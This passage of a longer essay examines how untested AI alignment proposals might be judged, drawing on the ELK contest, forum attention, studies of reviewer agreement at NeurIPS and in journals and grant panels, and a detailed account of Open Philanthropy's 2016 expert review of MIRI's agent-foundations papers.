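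The contest was an impressive review of untested proposals. Judges applied a written standard to nearly 200 ideas within a few months and publicly explained how the main families of proposal could fail. Newcomers could compete, and one winner had joined LessWrong only about a month earlier. People could also build on one another's ideas. In a comment on *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, an earlier prizewinner estimated that he would have been half as likely to come up with his idea without a public comment by Scott Viteri. He suggested that the organisers give Viteri a quarter of his own prize, and believed they had done so.

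The contest was less open than it sounds, however. Contestants sent their entries to the organisers in private documents, and the organisers did not publish them all. The organisers also both produced the counterexamples and judged the entries, and some of the counterexamples were uncertain. One family of proposals would compress the predicting AI's internal state until the reporter could no longer tell what a person would believe. The organisers acknowledged that their counterexample might need more computation than any real system could manage. They also admitted to many "fuzzy judgment calls", slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and mistakes they had no time to correct. They warned that failing to win a prize was not a consistent sign of a proposal's value.

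The winning ideas did not obviously shape the centre's later research either. The centre turned to formal explanations of how neural networks behave, which matches none of the six families of prizewinning proposals. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes one result, an algorithm that uses a network's weights to estimate its average output more efficiently than random sampling does. But the organisers also ran the contest to help people understand the problem well enough to contribute, and the centre's later research is a poor measure of whether it did.

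### Who gets the attention

Outside a contest, nobody has to read a post. By 2021 the Alignment Forum had about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments, an average of about 4.5 comments per post, and a comment may only thank the author. Attention also varies greatly between posts. For example, the report that introduced the diamond problem drew 88 comments in roughly its first year.

Even a well-known author may get no response. The ten posts in Abram Demski's collection *Pointing at Normativity* received between 0 and 18 comments each. Votes were a poor guide to the amount of discussion. The two posts that tied for the highest score, 46, had 13 and 5 comments, while a post with a score of 20 had 15. The agenda that Perret reviewed received the most comments, so the extra scrutiny went to work that had already received some.

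Reputation probably also affects votes. In *Emrik's Shortform*, Emrik argues that established authors on the EA Forum get extra votes for their reputation, which makes it harder for good newcomers and unusual views to get noticed. He suggests letting authors hide their names for a week. He offers no data and points out that reputation also helps readers find good posts. Readers can also upvote a post without checking its argument, so votes are especially uninformative about a long proof, which few people will finish.

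Some of the best criticism never becomes public. The researcher who was sceptical of forum reviews already sent comments to authors privately. He guessed that public versions would take about ten times as much work, because strangers would have to understand them and he would hold himself to a higher standard. Public reviews can also discourage authors from posting. One commenter on the 2021 project wanted reviewers to ask permission first, because fear of losing face already stopped many people, including accomplished ones, from sharing their work.

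Defenders of open criticism can fairly reply that conventional peer review has many of the same faults. Most submissions to JAIR never reach a reviewer, and NeurIPS reviewers need not check a whole proof. The forum commenters who missed the error in prover-estimator debate may have done no worse than typical referees. They also publicly raised doubts about the theorem's practical value that a referee might have shared only with the editor.

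The case for forums is weaker against the complaint that they certify nothing. The forum post *Idea: Open Access AI Safety Journal* lists, among the drawbacks of starting a journal, that preprints are good enough and that people can generally judge an article's quality by reading it. That may be true of other alignment researchers, but a hiring committee in a mathematics department is unlikely to read through a comment thread. Universities also generally don't reward experts for informal reviewing, as Riedel and colleagues note.

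A contest comes closer to solving both problems, because the organisers commit to judging the entries and outsiders can recognise a prize. But the Alignment Research Center could judge so many proposals only because they all addressed one narrowly defined problem, where a single plausible failure was enough to defeat an idea. A critic could think of a plausible failure for almost any broad design, including Scientist AI, and the organisers would then have to decide how likely that failure was.

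## Do reviewers agree, and do their judgements predict later value?

People who propose judging alignment work through journals, conferences, forums or contests all assume that informed readers can tell a promising idea from a weak one. Researchers have been testing that assumption in other fields since the 1960s by comparing different reviewers' judgements of the same paper or grant proposal, and sometimes by following the work for years to see what became of it.

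### Agreement beyond chance

When reviewers reject most papers, they will agree most of the time even if they accept mostly different papers. Suppose two reviewers read the same 100 papers and each accepts 10. If only 2 papers are accepted by both, they both reject 82 and split on 16, so they agree on 84.

Now suppose that each had picked 10 papers at random. On average they would both accept 1 paper and both reject 81, which makes 82 matches. By actually reading the papers, they gained only 2 matches out of a possible 18. A statistic called Cohen's kappa expresses this gain as a fraction:

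$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.84 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.11$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of papers on which the reviewers agreed, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would be expected to agree by chance. Kappa is 1 when reviewers always agree and 0 when they do no better than chance. The low kappa in this example reflects what an author would experience, since each reviewer rejected 8 of the 10 papers that the other accepted.

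Some researchers think kappa is too harsh. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal*, a study of a German journal, used an alternative statistic and argued that peer review is more reliable than its reputation suggests. Such statistics score the 84 matches above much higher. Which one to use depends on the question. The 82 joint rejections are reassuring to an editor who mainly wants to keep out bad papers, but they do not help someone who has written a good one.

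When reviewers give scores instead of verdicts, researchers usually report an intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the papers. An intraclass correlation of 0.3 means that 30% of the variation comes from those differences and the other 70% comes from differences between reviewers and from chance.

### Two committees at NeurIPS

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, describe an experiment they ran as program chairs of NeurIPS in 2014. They chose about a tenth of the submissions at random and sent each to two independent committees. Of the 166 papers that went through the whole process, both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on the other 43.

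Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment as program chairs in 2021, when the conference received more than five times as many submissions. They did not tell the reviewers which papers had a duplicate. They reported the experiment in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
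| Disagreement expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

These disagreement rates correspond to a kappa of about 0.31 in 2014 and 0.35 in 2021. The committees clearly did better than a lottery, and the conference's growth did not make its decisions noticeably more arbitrary. But about half of the accepted papers got in partly because of which committee read them. The 2014 estimate is imprecise because so few papers were accepted. Cortes and Lawrence calculate that a second committee might have accepted between 38% and a little over 60% of the papers accepted by the first.

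Many of the disputed papers were borderline. If a committee's borderline decisions count as agreeing with the other committee, disagreement in 2021 falls to 16.0%. But for 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite verdicts, each unanimously.

The 2021 experiment also shows that reviewers can miss serious errors. The chairs accepted a paper if either committee recommended it, unless somebody had found a fatal flaw. They rejected four papers on those grounds after one committee had recommended them. NeurIPS would have published all four if only that committee had read them. In two more cases the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal. So an author with a new theorem can't assume that a second set of reviewers would see the same problems.

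Beygelzimer and colleagues found that greater selectivity would make decisions more arbitrary. The two committees picked 29 and 25 of the duplicated papers for a talk or other special recognition, and only 3 papers were on both lists. The organisers chose these papers partly for their broad interest, which may be especially subjective. But decisions also became more arbitrary when Beygelzimer and colleagues raised the score needed for acceptance. This suggests that very selective venues, such as the NeurIPS position paper track and the leading philosophy journals, may make more arbitrary decisions.

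### Where the disagreement comes from

Cortes and Lawrence used about 6,000 review scores from 2014 to estimate how much of the inconsistency came from individual opinion. They modelled each score as a sum of three parts:

$$y_{i,j} = f_i + b_j + \epsilon_{i,j}$$

In this equation $f_i$ is what reviewers in general think of paper $i$, $b_j$ is how generous reviewer $j$ is with every paper, and $\epsilon_{i,j}$ is reviewer $j$'s particular opinion of paper $i$. Their variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Generosity therefore mattered little, and the conference already corrected for it. After that correction, about half of the remaining variation was opinion that other reviewers did not share.

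In a simulation with three reviewers per paper and this much individual opinion, a second committee accepted about 62% of the papers that the first accepted, which is at the top of the range for the real experiment. Much of the inconsistency could therefore come from conscientious reviewers who want different things from a paper. The term $f_i$, which Cortes and Lawrence call objective quality, is only the opinion that reviewers share. If every reviewer dislikes papers without experiments, that dislike lowers $f_i$ for those papers.

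In a survey that accompanied the 2021 experiment, even co-authors ranking the papers they had written together disagreed roughly a third of the time.

Estimates from more recent conferences are similar. *The Review Lottery* (2026) uses public reviews from ICLR, another large machine learning conference, to simulate pairs of committees for 2017 to 2025, and estimates disagreement at 20% to 25%. To set a human baseline for AI reviewers, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) examined 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences in several disciplines. When one review slot favoured one paper over another, a different slot favoured the same paper 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The true figure for human reviewers is probably higher, because the scores being compared usually came from different people with different standards.

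### Journals

Journal reviewers do not agree much more than conference reviewers do. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts and found an average kappa of 0.17 and an average intraclass correlation of 0.34. These figures are for individual reviewers, so they should be lower than those for NeurIPS committees, which pooled and discussed at least three reviews.

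The true level of agreement may be even lower. Small studies tended to report higher agreement than large ones, probably because a small study that found little agreement was hard to publish. When Bornmann and colleagues gave large studies more weight, the intraclass correlation fell to 0.23.

Bornmann and colleagues found no clear difference between disciplines in how much reviewers agreed, although natural scientists might be expected to agree more than social scientists because they share more theory. They thought this fitted the sociologist Stephen Cole's suggestion that every discipline lacks consensus at its research frontier. Nearly all untested alignment proposals are at such a frontier.

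### Grant proposals

Studies of grant review are especially relevant to untested proposals, because funders also judge work before it has results. In an early experiment, Cole, Cole and Simon (1981) had new reviewers assess 150 proposals to the US National Science Foundation. The reliability of a single review was 0.18 in chemical dynamics, 0.33 in solid-state physics and 0.37 in economics. Cole, Cole and Simon concluded that an applicant's success depended substantially on which reviewers happened to read the proposal.

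Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, they reported that reviewers did not agree at all about the applications' quality, or about what score a given number of strengths and weaknesses deserved.

This result is easy to misread because the NIH had funded all 25 applications. Reviewers may be able to tell strong applications from weak ones but still disagree about which of the strong ones is best, so a study of only funded applications can make them seem to be guessing. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) made this criticism of Pier and colleagues' study in *When zero may not be zero*, and added that with so few reviews, the true level of agreement could have been as high as 0.14.

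*Local versus global inter-rater reliability* examined 72 biomedical proposals, each scored by three reviewers. The reliability of a single reviewer's score was close to zero among the highest-scoring proposals alone, but 0.37 across the full range. Averaging the three reviewers' scores raises the full-range figure to more than 0.6. Reviewers could therefore separate strong proposals from weak ones reasonably well.

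In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether a proposal deserved funding for 81–82% of the weaker applications but only 33–35% of the top ones. Reviewers with more expertise agreed no more often. The low agreement on top applications is a problem for applicants to a fund that can support only a few proposals, because its reviewers have to choose among the strong ones.

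Discussion does not necessarily help either. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, ran four mock panels on funded NIH applications. Before discussion, agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. After discussion, agreement within each panel rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05, slightly worse than chance. Each panel had settled on its own idea of what a score meant. A funder who watched only one panel would have seen experts reach a consensus, but not that other panels were reaching different ones.

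The largest of these studies is also the most recent. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and published their analysis plan before running it. The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29, depending on the funder. If $\rho$ is the reliability of one review, the average of $k$ independent reviews has a reliability of

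$$\frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

At the Research Council of Norway, for example, a single review had a reliability of 0.23. The council used about 3.5 reviews per application, which gives an average score with a reliability of about 0.5. It would need 11 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability. Across the four funders, the number needed ranges from 8 to 14.

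Contrary to their prediction, Hesselberg and colleagues found that reviewers chosen for their knowledge of a proposal's subject disagreed about 15% more than general panel members. Specialists may notice more points on which informed people differ, and funders may send them the hardest applications. Either way, a journal that finds the right experts for an alignment paper should not expect them to agree. Reviewers whose role required a more thorough review did agree more, by about 6%.

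Only about 3% of the variation in disagreement came from stable habits of particular reviewers. Most of it depended on the application or on how a particular reviewer happened to read it, so removing unusually strict or lenient reviewers would achieve little. Hesselberg and colleagues think clearer criteria would help more, though only modestly.

Low agreement is common in grant review, but reviewers in some programmes agree much more. Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, found high agreement among expert reviewers on almost 25,000 proposals to a European fellowship programme, even before the reviewers discussed them. Differences in procedure and statistics make it hard to tell why agreement was higher in this programme.

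### Whether reviewers can pick winners

Reviewers might disagree often and still be right on average. To find out, Cortes and Lawrence compared the 2014 NeurIPS scores with the number of citations each paper had received seven years later. The correlation was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero, among the 414 accepted papers, and 0.22 among the 680 of 1,264 rejected papers that they traced. They concluded that reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. The most-cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

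The zero correlation for accepted papers may understate how well scores predict citations. Like the funded NIH applications, these papers all had fairly high scores, and a correlation is harder to detect when scores are similar. But a correlation of 0.22 is also weak, since it means that scores account for about 5% of the variation in citations on the logarithmic scale that Cortes and Lawrence used.

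Reviewers also said whether each paper might have a major impact, and their answers had a correlation of 0.16 with later citations. The best predictor was reviewers' confidence in their own reviews, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes reviewers confident and also attracts citations. If so, the first paper on an unfamiliar framework may get less confident reviews and fewer citations because its author is still working out how to explain it.

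Siler, Lee and Bero (2014) followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals. The journals published only 62 of them, and other journals later published 757 of the rest. Papers that reviewers liked better generally received more citations later. But the three journals had rejected the 14 most-cited papers, and editors had rejected 12 of the top 15 without sending them to reviewers.

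These numbers are weaker evidence against the editors than they seem. The three journals turned down about 94% of the manuscripts, so a lottery would have rejected all 14 of the top papers about 40% of the time. At least one journal had desk-rejected 77% of all the manuscripts, close to the 80% for the top 15. The editors didn't seem especially hostile to future successes, but they showed no sign of recognising them either, and expert editors are presumably expected to do better than chance.

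Decisions at a smaller journal matched later citations more closely. *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* examined the *Journal of Artificial Societies and Social Simulation*. Papers that the journal rejected and other journals later published received about 14 citations on average, while its own articles received about 34.

*The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* explains why comparisons between accepted and rejected papers are hard to interpret. A prominent journal attracts citations to whatever it publishes, which makes its editors look like better judges than they are. But authors often improve a rejected paper before another journal publishes it, which makes the original rejection look like a worse decision than it was.

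Evidence on grants is no stronger. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* (Guthrie, Ghiga and Wooding, 2017) concludes that peer review is "at best, a weak predictor of future research performance" (quoted in Hesselberg and colleagues).

### Whether reviewers penalise novelty

Many untested alignment proposals are also unusual, so a bias against novelty among reviewers would put them at a further disadvantage. Studies of this bias have reached different conclusions.

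Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran an experiment in which researchers scored proposals for medical research. The reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own expertise.

In *Bias against novelty in science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) counted a published paper as novel if its references combined journals that no earlier paper had cited together. Novel papers tended to appear in less prestigious journals and to take longer to attract citations, but they were more likely to end up among the most cited. A funder or employer who looked only at the first few years of citations would have undervalued them.

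Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is novel research worth doing?*, found that journals accepted the more novel papers somewhat more often, contrary to the expected penalty. They had data on submissions to 49 journals, including rejected papers, and they also measured novelty by unusual combinations of references.

These results can all be true. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan studied only published papers, so they could not tell whether prestigious journals had rejected the novel ones or had never received them. Teplitskiy and colleagues could see what authors submitted, but some authors may not have submitted their strangest work to the journals in the study. Boudreau and colleagues' reviewers judged plans rather than finished papers. A finished experiment gives reviewers some evidence that a risky idea worked, which a plan lacks. Untested alignment proposals are closer to plans, so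 the penalty that Boudreau and colleagues found is the more relevant result.

Unusual references are also a poor guide to conceptual novelty. A paper that proposed a radical theory of rational choice but cited only the usual philosophy journals would count as conventional.

### Why citations say little about alignment ideas

Most studies of whether reviewers' judgements predict a paper's later value use citations to measure that value, because citations are easy to count. But citations measure how much attention a paper receives, and a flawed proposal can attract plenty of it. For example, researchers who write about obfuscated arguments, a serious objection to debate, have to cite the 2018 debate paper. This raises its citation count about as much as if they had confirmed that debate works.

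Citation counts may understate the value of useful negative results. Once somebody has proved that an approach to alignment can't succeed, other theorists have little reason to write papers that cite the proof. Citation counts also often miss forum posts, which is where Barnes and Christiano reported the problem of obfuscated arguments.

Citations also favour work that people can use immediately. Many of the most-cited papers in science describe widely used methods rather than major discoveries. In AI, a training method that makes today's chatbots more helpful can attract thousands of citations, whether or not it would restrain a much more capable system. A theory about such a system might be correct but have almost no users until somebody builds the system.

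Checking what happened to an untested alignment proposal's specific claims would be more informative than counting its citations. The coin game that Langosco and colleagues built is evidence for *Risks from Learned Optimization*, because the agent failed in roughly the way the paper had warned about. The correction to the main theorem on prover-estimator debate is evidence that the theorem's first version was unreliable. But collecting this evidence takes an expert's time for every proposal, and some claims will stay unresolved for many years.

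### What carries over to untested alignment work

Grant proposals are the closest match for untested alignment proposals. But a biologist applying to the NIH usually plans to use methods that reviewers know, and the funder can look at the results a few years later. A reviewer of the Scientist AI proposal has to judge a kind of system that nobody has built. Reviewers would probably agree no more about Scientist AI than they do about a biology grant.

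The problem is probably smaller for theorems. Reviewers who check a proof carefully should usually agree on whether it is valid, although the 2021 NeurIPS committees showed that one group can miss a flaw that another considers fatal. In the Norwegian data, reviewers disagreed least about mathematics and natural science and most about the humanities. That might suggest that reviewers would disagree more about conceptual designs than about theorems, but the gap was modest and may only reflect how one funder ran its humanities panels.

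Reviewers are likely to disagree more about whether a theorem matters than about its quality. At NeurIPS in 2014, two committees scored the same papers. Their average quality scores had a correlation of 0.55, while their judgements of potential impact had a correlation of 0.27. Part of this gap arose because reviewers could give only two answers about impact but ten about quality. Still, reviewers in a trial at a biology journal were also more consistent about quality than about impact.

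Some of this disagreement is legitimate. Suppose two reviewers agree that a theorem in infra-Bayesianism is correct. One expects dangerous AI within three years and wants methods that developers can use now, while the other expects it to take decades and thinks better foundations are worth the wait. Neither has misread the paper. Bornmann and colleagues cite researchers who regard very high agreement as a bad sign, because the editor may have chosen reviewers who think alike.

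An average score does not show whether reviewers disagreed or why. On the six-point NeurIPS scale, a paper rated 6 and 2 has the same average as a paper rated 4 by both reviewers. The first paper may present a risky idea that deserves a small grant, or it may contain an error that only one reviewer noticed. An editor needs to find out which before deciding. Cortes and Lawrence recommend that reviewers score rigour, clarity, originality and significance separately, and that the committee decide openly how to combine the scores.

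Legitimate disagreement between reviewers can still be unfair to authors. Hesselberg and colleagues compare review to taking someone's temperature twice, moments apart. If the readings differ by 3°C, the thermometer is useless, however good the reason for the difference. An employer should not give much weight to a decision that different reviewers would have reversed.

More consistent reviewing would not always be better, however. Cortes and Lawrence argue that if reviewers are going to make mistakes, it is better if they make different ones. If every reviewer marks down papers that lack an experiment, a good conceptual paper will be marked down everywhere. When reviewers vary, its author can resubmit it and may find a more sympathetic committee. At least 427 of the papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 later appeared at other venues. Conceptual designs can be submitted to fewer venues, so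 bad luck at one hurts their authors more.

None of these studies specifically examined untested alignment proposals. The 2016 review of papers by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit known for agent foundations, is a detailed case rather than a controlled study. An alignment funder could copy the NeurIPS experiment by sending the same applications to two panels that don't communicate, but it would need to duplicate a large share of them. NeurIPS duplicated 170 papers in 2014, and each committee accepted about 43 of them, which gave only a rough estimate of how many accepted papers a second committee would also have accepted. UK AISI's fund, which supported just over 60 projects in its 2025 round, would have to send most of its applications to both panels to learn as much.

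## What expert reviewers made of MIRI's theoretical papers

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a funder of work on risks from advanced AI, had to decide how much money to give the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its staff found MIRI's research hard to assess because MIRI worked outside academia, on problems that did not always belong to an established subfield, and few people had the background to judge its papers. The staff therefore organised what is still the best-documented expert review of untested alignment theory.

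### Who reviewed what

MIRI sent five results from the previous 18 months, all from its agent foundations programme. One was about how a program can reason about programs like itself. The other four were about logical uncertainty, the problem of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has had time to prove or disprove. For example, nobody knows the $10^{100}$th decimal digit of π, so it seems reasonable to give each of the ten possible digits a 10% chance. Standard probability theory does not allow this, because the digit follows from the definition of π, so the probability that it is a 7 has to be 0 or 1.

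The first result was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar that had already appeared at a conference on theorem proving. The second was an unfinished draft by Kosoy, who later co-invented infra-Bayesianism. The third and fourth were the preprints *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*. The fifth, logical induction, was not yet written up.

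Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Christiano and Amodei later co-wrote the 2018 debate proposal. Two advisers read each of the first four papers. Open Philanthropy also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as external reviewers. Two of them read each of the second, third and fourth papers, but only one read the first, because so few people knew the subject. (That makes seven external reviews, although there were eight reviewers.) MIRI wanted to keep the fifth result confidential, so no outsider reviewed it. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, an Open Philanthropy program officer, heard it presented in person and wrote their own reviews.

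The two groups answered different questions. Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, explained the plan in an email that Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, later published. According to *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016), external reviewers were to set AI risk aside and judge whether the arguments were reasonable, how new and difficult the results were, and whether the results improved understanding of reasoning when there is too little time to deduce everything. To judge difficulty, they were asked whether a graduate student could make similar progress in a month or whether it would take one of a few specialists six months.

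The advisers judged a result's significance in two steps. They first considered how much progress it made on MIRI's agenda, whatever they thought of that agenda, and then how much the risk from AI would fall with more results like it. Their forms also included a question about the most likely ways the work could turn out to be relevant or irrelevant to the safety of future systems.

Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, including many conversations with MIRI staff. The advisers and the funder's staff then met for a full day to compare their impressions.

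Open Philanthropy, unlike a journal, was deciding about a whole research programme, and it considered correctness, relevance and promise separately. It also let MIRI predict the reviews before they were written and answer them publicly afterwards. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains all five external reviews of the three finished papers, but only four of the six reviews by advisers, because one adviser did not agree to publication.

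The funder had asked for a selection that favoured newer staff, partly because Christiano might have collaborated on older work, so the five results were not simply MIRI's best. They did not include a game theory paper that Soares had also listed, which he thought was more likely to impress outsiders than the theorem-proving paper. A mainstream AI conference later accepted the game theory paper.

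### An impressive paper on a doubtful problem

Fallenstein and Kumar's paper was about software that rewrites itself. For example, an operating system might be forbidden to overwrite a certain file but allowed to replace its own code if it first proves that the new version will obey the same rule. The new version could also replace itself after such a proof, so the old version has to show that the new one's proofs are reliable. Gödel showed that a consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. This makes it hard for a program to show that a successor's proofs are reliable when the successor reasons exactly as it does.

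Fallenstein and Kumar's solution used a series of progressively weaker assumptions. A program that assumes the existence of $n$ extremely large infinite sets can verify a successor that assumes $n-1$ of them, which can verify one that assumes $n-2$, and so on. A larger $n$ allows more rounds of replacement. They implemented this in HOL, an established system for checking proofs by computer.

The external reviewer in Open Philanthropy's collection called Fallenstein and Kumar's results "an important milestone" and guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. The reviewer also pointed out two gaps that a non-expert might easily miss. Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried their method on a self-updating program, and they did not seem to have built the proof checker that such a program would need.

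Both advisers said they were not well qualified to judge the mathematics, though one thought it was the most impressive MIRI work they knew of. Both also doubted that the problem would matter, because they expected real AI systems to rely more on heuristics or probabilities than on formal proof. But they drew different conclusions. One rated the paper "fairly typical" of AI safety research. This adviser found its assumptions about future AI somewhat less plausible than those behind some other safety work, but thought the case for its relevance was much stronger if those assumptions held. The adviser added that anyone who thought the answer was obvious had probably not engaged seriously with MIRI's argument.

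The other adviser rated the paper less promising than usual. Even if future AI reasoned by proving theorems, the adviser expected easier ways around Gödel's result, such as adding a new assumption for each generation of the program. The adviser also thought such an AI was probably further off, which made the problem less urgent. The two advisers had similar expectations about future AI but disagreed about how much credit a paper deserves for being useful in an unlikely case.

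Soares agreed that nobody would build advanced AI out of theorem provers, but replied that if a heuristic approximates a method that cannot work, the heuristic probably won't work very well. In his view, logic was the best tool available for studying how a program could reason about itself.

### Two papers that left reviewers cold

*Inductive Coherence* was about probabilities that respect logic. For instance, if two statements exclude each other, their probabilities should not add up to more than 1. No program can compute perfectly coherent probabilities for all of arithmetic, so the paper defined a program whose estimates become coherent in the limit.

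The first external reviewer thought the theorems seemed correct but saw little use for them. The algorithm was extremely slow. Worse, the reviewer strongly suspected that no program could work out how far today's estimate is from the final one, which a person who has to act today needs to know. The second external reviewer wanted natural examples in which the new method gave sensible probabilities and older methods did not. Soares conceded that the lack of examples was a weakness. He was less worried about speed, because the best existing theories of ideal reasoning could not be computed at all.

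The first reviewer, who was enthusiastic about the general area, had also looked "not very carefully" at two or three other MIRI papers and wrote that their authors were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities". If this had been a journal review, readers would never have seen the remark, but it might well have influenced the editor.

The published adviser's review of *Inductive Coherence* argued more specifically that safety depends on how a system reasons when it has to act, while the paper's definition describes how well it will eventually reason. A system that meets the definition can be certain today of something it has not proved, as long as it would correct itself with enough further computation. A system that fails to notice a pattern can still be perfectly safe if it knows how uncertain it is. The adviser preferred work such as double Q-learning, which corrects a popular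 learning algorithm's tendency to overestimate how good its situation is, but thought it "very possible" that they had misjudged the paper's result.

*Asymptotic Convergence* was about predicting the results of computations that take longer and longer to finish. Scott Garrabrant, Soares and Jessica Taylor showed that no method can always do as well as whichever forecaster turns out to have been best. They then gave an algorithm that eventually matches an ideal forecaster if it has one to learn from.

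The two external reviewers of this paper disagreed on basic matters of fact. One thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two, while the other thought an expert would need a couple of weeks, and perhaps another month or two to write a correct proof. One believed that nobody else had studied unbounded delays, but the other listed nine earlier publications on delayed feedback and said that a 2013 result already covered unbounded delays. An editor who received only one report would have formed a very different view of how the paper related to earlier work depending on which report it was.

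The reviewer who knew the literature also found gaps in the proof of a lemma that the main theorem needed. In one place, the proof used a bound on the chance that a random quantity exceeds a number fixed in advance, but the number it inserted was itself random. The bound does not hold then, because the number could be the random quantity itself. The reviewer said the result could not be considered established but could probably be repaired with considerable effort. The second external reviewer complained more generally of hand-waving. The adviser whose review was published found the paper's technical quality reasonable and did not report these gaps.

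Soares admitted that the proof was "a bit lax", and Taylor posted clarifications that filled in the disputed steps. The same reviewer also asked why the paper did not use the standard method of trusting each forecaster in proportion to its record. Soares rejected this objection, replying that the method fails on an example in the paper. In the example, outcomes come in longer and longer runs, each decided by a single coin toss, and nobody sees any outcome in a run until the run is over. After a long run of heads, the standard method puts nearly all its trust in the forecaster who always predicts heads, although the next run is just as likely to be tails.

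The adviser doubted that the paper made much progress but thought logical uncertainty was worth studying, because AI built on better-understood principles would probably be safer. After talking to the other reviewers, the adviser added a connection to the problem of AI systems that face situations unlike those in their training. They had not originally appreciated this connection, which is a point in favour of letting reviewers discuss a paper.

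Kosoy's draft got very mixed reviews, according to Open Philanthropy, which did not publish them because the work was unfinished.

### The verdict and the grant

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI's work was technically nontrivial but, apart from the theorem-proving paper, unimpressive. It compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers thought a supervised student would have done substantially more in the same time.

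The advisers generally did not believe that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial to making AI safe. Some thought solutions would help but be hard to find. The advisers strongly agreed that the agenda was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Some still thought versions of the agenda could be very valuable if researchers pursued them well. The funder called its own view of the agenda's potential "particularly tentative".

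MIRI could have used $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more full-time researchers. Open Philanthropy gave it $500,000, and its reasons for making the grant mostly had little to do with the papers. MIRI had been among the first to describe the alignment problem in detail, its unusual approach added variety to a small field, and its senior staff had given a lot of time to the review. Open Philanthropy also doubted its own judgement. Christiano, who had thought about these topics for longer than the other advisers, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work.

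The funder wrote that it could have made a case for giving anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year, so the amount was still largely a matter of judgement, even after work by 12 reviewers, a day-long meeting and 100 hours of study by one person.

### What Soares had predicted

Before sending out the papers, Beckstead asked Soares to estimate the chances that external reviewers would find each one good, bad or "meh". Soares warned that he had not thought very hard about the numbers.

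| Paper | Good | Meh | Bad | What external reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem proving | 10% | 65% | 25% | One reviewer, who praised it highly |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Two reviewers, neither much impressed |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 8% | 57% | 35% | Two reviewers, who saw little of significance and doubted the proofs |
| Kosoy's draft | 25% | 35% | 40% | Unpublished; very mixed overall |

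Soares was most wrong about the theorem-proving paper. He had expected most reviewers not to understand it, and a few to dismiss it as impossible because of Gödel. One favourable review can't show that the 10% chance he gave it was too low, since events given a 10% chance should happen about one time in ten. But the funder had worked to find a reviewer who knew the field, and that reviewer understood the paper and its limits very well. Soares may have underestimated how much a good match between paper and reviewer would help.

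He was right that the two preprints would get a cool reception, and partly right about the reasons. He expected people to complain that *Asymptotic Convergence* ignored the usual simplifications, and they did. But he also wrote that he would be "quite surprised" if reviewers found serious technical flaws. Taylor's clarifications suggest that the gaps were in the written proof, not the theorem, but the proof as submitted would not have satisfied a careful referee.

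The advisers' ratings were closer to his expectations. He had given a 20% chance that they would consider *Inductive Coherence* a good contribution to reducing AI risk, and a 15% chance for the theorem-proving paper. No published review by an adviser rated either paper above typical safety research.

Soares also told Beckstead that he considered the two preprints a single result and that neither algorithm was very interesting alone. One algorithm respected logical relations between statements and the other learned statistical patterns. MIRI was surprised that the simplest ways of doing these two things seemed incompatible. The incompatibility was easy to miss when reviewing the papers separately, but the adviser who reviewed *Inductive Coherence* noticed it in a MIRI blog post and thought it perhaps more interesting than the paper.

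### Ideas that look too simple

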